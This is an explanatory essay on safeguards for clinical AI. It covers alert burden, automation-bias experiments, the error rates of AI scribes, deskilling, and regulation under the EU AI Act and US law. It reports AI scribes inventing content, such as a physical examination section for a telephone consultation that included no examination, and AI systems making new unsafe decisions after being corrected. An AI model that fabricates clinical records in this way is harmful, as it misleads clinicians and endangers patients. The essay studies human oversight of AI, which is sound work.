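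Studies that measure both accuracy and local fit are rare. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (2026) found verified measures of workflow or process in only 13 of the records it reviewed (4.7 per cent). *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* reports data that such studies could use, in the form of 98 comments from clinicians who overrode a blood pressure alert. Some clinicians wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, which is a problem of relevance. Others wrote that the decision belonged to another doctor or that the alert disrupted their work, which are problems of fit.

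A proper test would score the design-reality gap on each ward before launch and then have reviewers judge which alerts were relevant. Suppose 10 per cent of alerts are relevant on each of a study's 20 wards. If staff bypass 60 per cent of the relevant alerts on the ten wards with the largest gaps and 30 per cent on the others, the gap score predicts a difference that alert burden can't explain. If they bypass about 45 per cent on both sets of wards, the gap score doesn't improve the prediction.

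### A cause of false alerts or a new name for them

A supporter of the gap model could count alert burden as a gap under processes or time, because the design assumes that staff have time to check every alert and they don't. But almost any problem fits some dimension of the model, so this classification explains something only if an assessor could find the mismatch before launch and use it to forecast how many irrelevant alerts staff will get or how many they can handle.

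An assessor could sometimes predict excessive alerts. *Barriers and facilitators to effective electronic health record-based sepsis screening* (2024) describes a children's intensive care unit in which sepsis alerts appeared more than twice as often as they should have. Routine breathing treatments triggered about 15 per cent of the alerts. Others recurred because nurses had not completed a follow-up form in the way the software required. Someone who spent a day on the unit with a list of the alert's triggers could have predicted both problems.

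*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* gives similar examples. One alert about patients' home medicines appeared when doctors opened the task before pharmacists had finished their part. Another, about suicide risk, relied on old diagnoses in the patient's problem list, such as depression, instead of the reason for admission. In these cases, the software's assumptions about local work produced the irrelevant alerts, so the design-reality gap is a cause of the alert burden.

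The design-reality gap model adds nothing to the forecast when the alert burden comes from the rarity of a disease. If 1 per cent of patients have the condition, a tool that catches 80 per cent of cases and has 90 per cent specificity will give about 12 false alerts for every true one. An assessor could record this as a large "process gap", but would first have to calculate the alert burden, and that calculation alone would produce the forecast.

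The number of alerts comes from the arithmetic, but the time available to check them depends on the ward. If a nurse gets 20 alerts in a shift and each takes two minutes to check, the design only works if the nurse has 40 spare minutes. Equally accurate alerts are therefore manageable on a ward with an hour to spare but not on one with ten minutes. The gap model correctly treats this shortage of time as a local mismatch.

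In the children's intensive care unit, removing every alert that came from breathing treatments would still have left more than 1.7 times as many alerts as the unit wanted. A hospital can find out how much of its alert burden comes from poor fit by running an alert silently for a month, as the Saudi wards did before their turn to switch it on, and sorting the false alerts by cause. It can fix the false alerts that come from local routines before staff see any. For the rest, it has to choose between a less sensitive threshold and more staff time.

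## When the safeguard is the clinician's own check

Some clinical AI tools raise no alerts. They draft a note or suggest a diagnosis and rely on a clinician to catch any mistake before it affects the patient. That safeguard can fail without anyone dismissing a warning, because a clinician who is busy or convinced by the output may accept it unchecked.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, describe a telephone consultation in which the clinician says they would normally examine the patient but can't. The AI scribe, software that drafts a note from a consultation, still produced a physical examination section describing the patient's rash. Anyone who signed that note without reading it would have put an examination that never happened into the patient's record.

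### What happens to AI-written notes

Fox and colleagues ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes. They counted an error only if AI reviewers tried and failed to refute it, and found at least one in 31.3 per cent of the 565 notes. The rate falls to 24.8 per cent if invented identities and dates are excluded, since a patient record would normally have supplied those details. In a sample of the notes, the share containing an error ranged from 28 to 97 per cent depending on the standard used. The notes were uncorrected drafts, so these are error rates before a clinician's review.

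*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on drafts from real clinics. In 2024, 31 physicians at the University of California, Davis, used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and assessed 356 of the drafts. They found omissions in 18 per cent of the assessed drafts and made-up information in 11.5 per cent. Nineteen drafts (5.3 per cent) had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it.

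The scribe's supplier had editing data for 960 notes, and physicians had left 143 of them (14.9 per cent) unchanged. If those 143 had the average rate of dangerous errors, about eight notes would have gone into the record with a dangerous error. The real number could be lower, because physicians have less reason to edit a good draft, or higher, if they skipped reading when they were busiest. Nobody can tell which, because the error assessments and the editing data come from different samples.

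An unedited note is weak evidence that the physician skipped the check, because about two-thirds of the assessed drafts had nothing wrong with them. Physicians changed something in 85 per cent of the notes with editing data, so they seem to have read most drafts, at least in part. But the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9 to 69.3 per cent across physicians, and they probably did not all check equally carefully.

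Their changes probably affected clinical content as well as wording. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, an analysis of 200 consultations, clinicians most often changed orders for tests and procedures (40.0 per cent) and rarely changed language style (7.2 per cent). *For the record*, a review, cites evidence that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It warns that omissions are harder to catch, because the reader has to notice what is missing.

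### Deliberately wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT's recommendations, and about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Half of the physicians, chosen at random, got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the cases.

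Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed ones scored 73.3 per cent. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the scores are averages over all six cases, the effect on the three cases with flawed recommendations was probably larger.

The comparison group received good advice, so part of the difference between the groups comes from help that the other group didn't get. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) compared wrong advice with no advice in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They asked 259 American hospital clinicians to treat hypothetical patients with acute respiratory failure. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with an AI. The researchers deliberately included cases in which the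 AI's prediction was wrong. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness may explain some of the drop in accuracy.

The drop was smaller in the dermatology experiment in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (2026).

| Experiment | Accuracy with wrong advice | Accuracy in comparison | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues, Pakistan | 73.3% | 84.9% | Physicians with unaltered advice |
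| Jabbour and colleagues, United States | 50% | 62% | Clinicians without AI |
| *Measuring Human Resilience*, dermatology | 43.9% | 51.0% | Baseline |

Such experiments show what happens when AI is wrong, but not whether it does more harm than good. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, left an AI's natural mistakes in place. In their study, 46 dermatology physicians answered questions alone and then with the AI's answer in view, and accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The physicians switched to the AI's answer in 110 of the 171 cases where they were wrong and it was right, but gave up their own answer in 17 of the 48 where they were right and it was wrong.

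At those rates, the AI would lower the physicians' average accuracy only if it were wrong more than about 43 per cent of the time, assuming that its mistakes were unrelated to theirs. Qazi and colleagues put errors in half of the cases, so their trial is a good test of the clinician's check but a poor guide to the overall effect of an accurate tool.

Doctors can also agree with a wrong AI answer without relying on it. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 difficult consultations with simulated patients. When the AI was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave the same diagnosis 55.8 per cent of the time. Doctors who couldn't see it still gave that diagnosis 38.8 per cent of the time, presumably because the same symptoms misled them. The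 difference could be due to chance, and one of the researchers works for the company that makes the tool. Even so, a hospital that counted every shared mistake as over-reliance would exaggerate the problem.

Evidence from real care is more limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical classifier could hardly distinguish notes by doctors who had the chatbot's help from notes by doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it can't show whether doctors caught individual errors. At Penda, clinicians at least partly adopted more than half of AI Consult's potentially harmful recommendations.

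In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested whether experience teaches clinicians when to distrust a tool. They asked 105 physicians to decide whether to treat each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were meaningless, because in both groups 70 per cent of treated patients and 20 per cent of untreated ones recovered.

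Although the physicians saw every result immediately, they treated 89 per cent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 per cent of the others, and rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second. The right answer was 50 for both. By treating the first group more often, they also saw more recoveries in it, which seemed to confirm the label. Real patients recover more slowly and less predictably, so learning from them would probably be harder.

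### Too little time or skill to check

The design-reality gap model offers a simple explanation for over-reliance. Designers who depend on a clinician's check assume that the clinician has time to read the output, enough skill to spot a mistake and perhaps a senior colleague to ask. If a clinic lacks these, its staff can't provide that check.

The evidence is strongest for skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI.

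| Radiologists' experience | Accuracy with correct suggestions | Accuracy with wrong suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups did about equally well when the suggestions were correct. A manager who looked only at these ordinary cases could easily conclude that an inexperienced radiologist was as good a safeguard as an expert.

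Jabbour and colleagues found a similar pattern. Wrong predictions lowered accuracy by 18 points among nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 among physicians, although the study was too small to test that difference. In the ear-disease experiment by Yi and colleagues, professors who disagreed with the AI accepted its advice 66 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for senior trainees and 80 per cent for junior ones. But clinicians who are worse at checking an AI because they lack skill also benefit more from a good one. The AI in this experiment was usually right, and the junior trainees who rejected its advice reached the correct diagnosis in only 8 of 48 cases.

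The evidence on time pressure is less clear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7 per cent) they abandoned a correct judgement because of wrong AI advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates less accurate. Clinicians may face far greater time pressure in a real clinic than an experiment can imitate. *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI-drafted note. At that rate, the nurse with thirty patients waiting would spend two and a quarter hours editing notes.

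A test of the gap model would need to put the same tool into well-staffed and badly staffed clinics and compare how many errors got through. None of these experiments did that. Wrong advice had effects of similar size in Pakistan and the United States, but the two experiments differed too much for a fair comparison.

### Why a good fit can weaken the check

A small design-reality gap may also make clinicians more likely to skip their own check. A tool that gives a clear answer at the right moment leaves a clinician with little reason to stop and think. In the gap model, these qualities count as a close fit and so as a reason to expect success.

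Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. An answer that is waiting when the clinician opens the record is convenient but has this drawback. It may still be worth having. In a trial by Everett and colleagues, summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved diagnosis whether doctors got its opinion before or after forming their own.

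Features meant to help clinicians check an AI's answers can also weaken that check. The AI in Chanda and colleagues' study cited its sources so that physicians could verify its answers. Physicians kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no citation supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought one did. The numbers are small, and the physicians judged the citations themselves, so the wrong answers that seemed supported may have been more persuasive to begin with.

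Abstention has a different drawback. Jabbour and colleagues showed some clinicians a version of the AI that hid its wrong predictions and displayed a message saying it deferred to them. Unnecessary treatment returned to its usual level, but clinicians still missed 42 per cent of the treatments that patients needed, compared with 31 per cent when they worked alone. They may have taken an abstention to mean that the patient didn't have the condition, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it didn't mean this. The increase in missed treatments was 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used decision support and 2 among those who had. The safety feature protected patients less than its designers would have expected, even though no one bypassed it.

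Prompting clinicians to check AI recommendations more closely can help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians trained in AI diagnosed six cases using ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic light that rated each recommendation. They scored 7.6 points higher than the other half (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Three other language models produced the ratings, so this safeguard itself relies partly on AI. A green light on a wrong answer could be as harmful as a convincing citation.

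Regular use of AI may also erode the skill clinicians need to check it. eWeek's *Doctors Got Worse at Cancer Screening After Using AI Helpers* covers a study of 19 experienced colonoscopists in Poland. The colonoscopists found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of procedures before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of the procedures they later did without it. Changes in patients or workload could explain part of the fall. If AI caused the fall, an assessor who scored staff skills before launch would have recorded a small design-reality gap that the tool then widened.

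Both predictions can be right, because a tool may fit the working day well and still assume that staff check its advice more carefully than they do. Good fit can offset poor checking in the total gap score, so measuring the checking directly would be more useful. Before launch, an assessor could give staff 20 practice cases with AI advice, including five where the advice contains a known error, and count how many of the errors they catch.

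The practice cases would also have to include good advice that staff might wrongly reject. In the dermatology experiment, participants resisted misleading advice in about 85 per cent of the cases where their own answer was right, but accepted correct advice in only about 10 per cent of the cases where it would have helped. People who ignored the AI completely would catch every planted error but gain nothing from the tool. Medical Economics describes research in which adding a human check made results worse than the AI's alone when the AI was more accurate than the human.

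### Chatbots outside approved systems

When a clinician asks a general chatbot a question on a personal phone, nobody else has set an alert threshold and no manager can see how often the answers are wrong, so the clinician's judgement is the only safeguard. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) points out that developers expect physicians to review every output and take responsibility for it, although the models can't reliably flag uncertain answers.

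Qazi and colleagues' trial comes closest to this situation. The advice came from a general chatbot and physicians were free to ignore it, but that freedom did not protect them. In real use, unlike in the trial, clinicians write their own questions and may leave out the detail that matters. Reviewing the answer won't necessarily reveal the omission.

A chatbot on a phone also lacks the local adjustments that Penda made to AI Consult. In every conversation, the clinician has to tell it which drugs are in stock, which tests the clinic can do and what the national guidelines recommend.

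The gap model suggests that staff will turn to chatbots where the official software suits them badly, although chatbots, like WhatsApp, may attract them even where it suits them well. This is hard to test because hospital logs don't record what people type into their own phones. A hospital that offers an approved chatbot can at least check a sample of the answers, while only banning chatbots may make their use even harder to monitor.

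### What the law demands

The EU's AI Act classes many medical devices as high-risk AI. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on them, disregard or override their output, and switch them off. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give those people support.

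The Act also requires developers to assess the risks of "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which it defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour. Entering a made-up oxygen reading, as in the invented clinic, arguably qualifies. If a gap assessment could reliably predict such entries, a developer would find it hard to call them unforeseeable. European law on medical devices already requires manufacturers to consider foreseeable misuse.

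An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. A general chatbot may fall outside these duties, because whether a system counts as high-risk depends largely on the purpose its developer states.

The Act requires conditions for good oversight, but it doesn't set a share of errors that overseers must catch. Awareness of over-reliance is a weak protection, since 20 hours of training did not prevent it in Pakistan. The power to reject an output may not be enough either. Chen and colleagues tested what AI systems did after a reviewer rejected a mistaken decision in a simulated case. Rejection alone fixed 24.8 per cent of the errors, while a correction with reasons fixed 73.6 per cent. But new and potentially unsafe decisions followed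 30.2 per cent of the explained corrections, compared with 19.7 per cent of the rejections alone, so a reviewer has to keep checking the system's decisions after intervening.

In the United States, the clinician's check can determine whether a product counts as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from device regulation. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images doesn't qualify. In January 2026 the Food and Drug Administration relaxed its approach, saying it did not intend to enforce device rules against otherwise exempt software that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

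This test concerns what the software allows a clinician to do, not whether anyone at a particular clinic has the time or knowledge to do it. Citations seem to help a product pass, yet the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study were most easily misled when a citation appeared to support a wrong answer.

### A guaranteed override in sub-Saharan Africa

*Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, an August 2026 proposal by Percy Brown and Kweku Yamoah, addresses AI whose output takes effect with no human review required. They want every such system to have an override that lets a patient or clinician ask for a human professional to review the result before anyone acts on it. Patients would also have to be told in plain language that a computer had analysed their data, and be given an explanation they could understand.

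Brown and Yamoah cite software in Tanzania that checks chest X-rays for tuberculosis. If it misses the disease, a patient may go home untreated and infect others. In Ghana, people describe their symptoms to chatbots on their phones and may get advice without a clinician involved. Few African countries had drafted a national AI strategy by 2024, and none had implemented formal AI regulation, so the proposal relies partly on buyers to insist on an override.

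The proposal itself has a design-reality gap. Health services buy the tuberculosis software largely because they have too few people who can read X-rays, but an override needs such a person. If the nearest reader is in another city, the guarantee may amount to a referral that many patients never follow up, as in the Tanzanian eye-screening trial. Patients who receive a false all-clear also have little reason to ask for a review.

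Brown and Yamoah present their principles as hypotheses and call for research on whether overrides are feasible in clinics with few resources. The most practical kind of override seems to be remote review, like that of rejected eye photographs in Thailand. If a clinic screens 200 people a day and one in ten asks for a review, someone would need to read 20 X-rays a day. A health ministry could check whether it has someone to do this before it promises the override.
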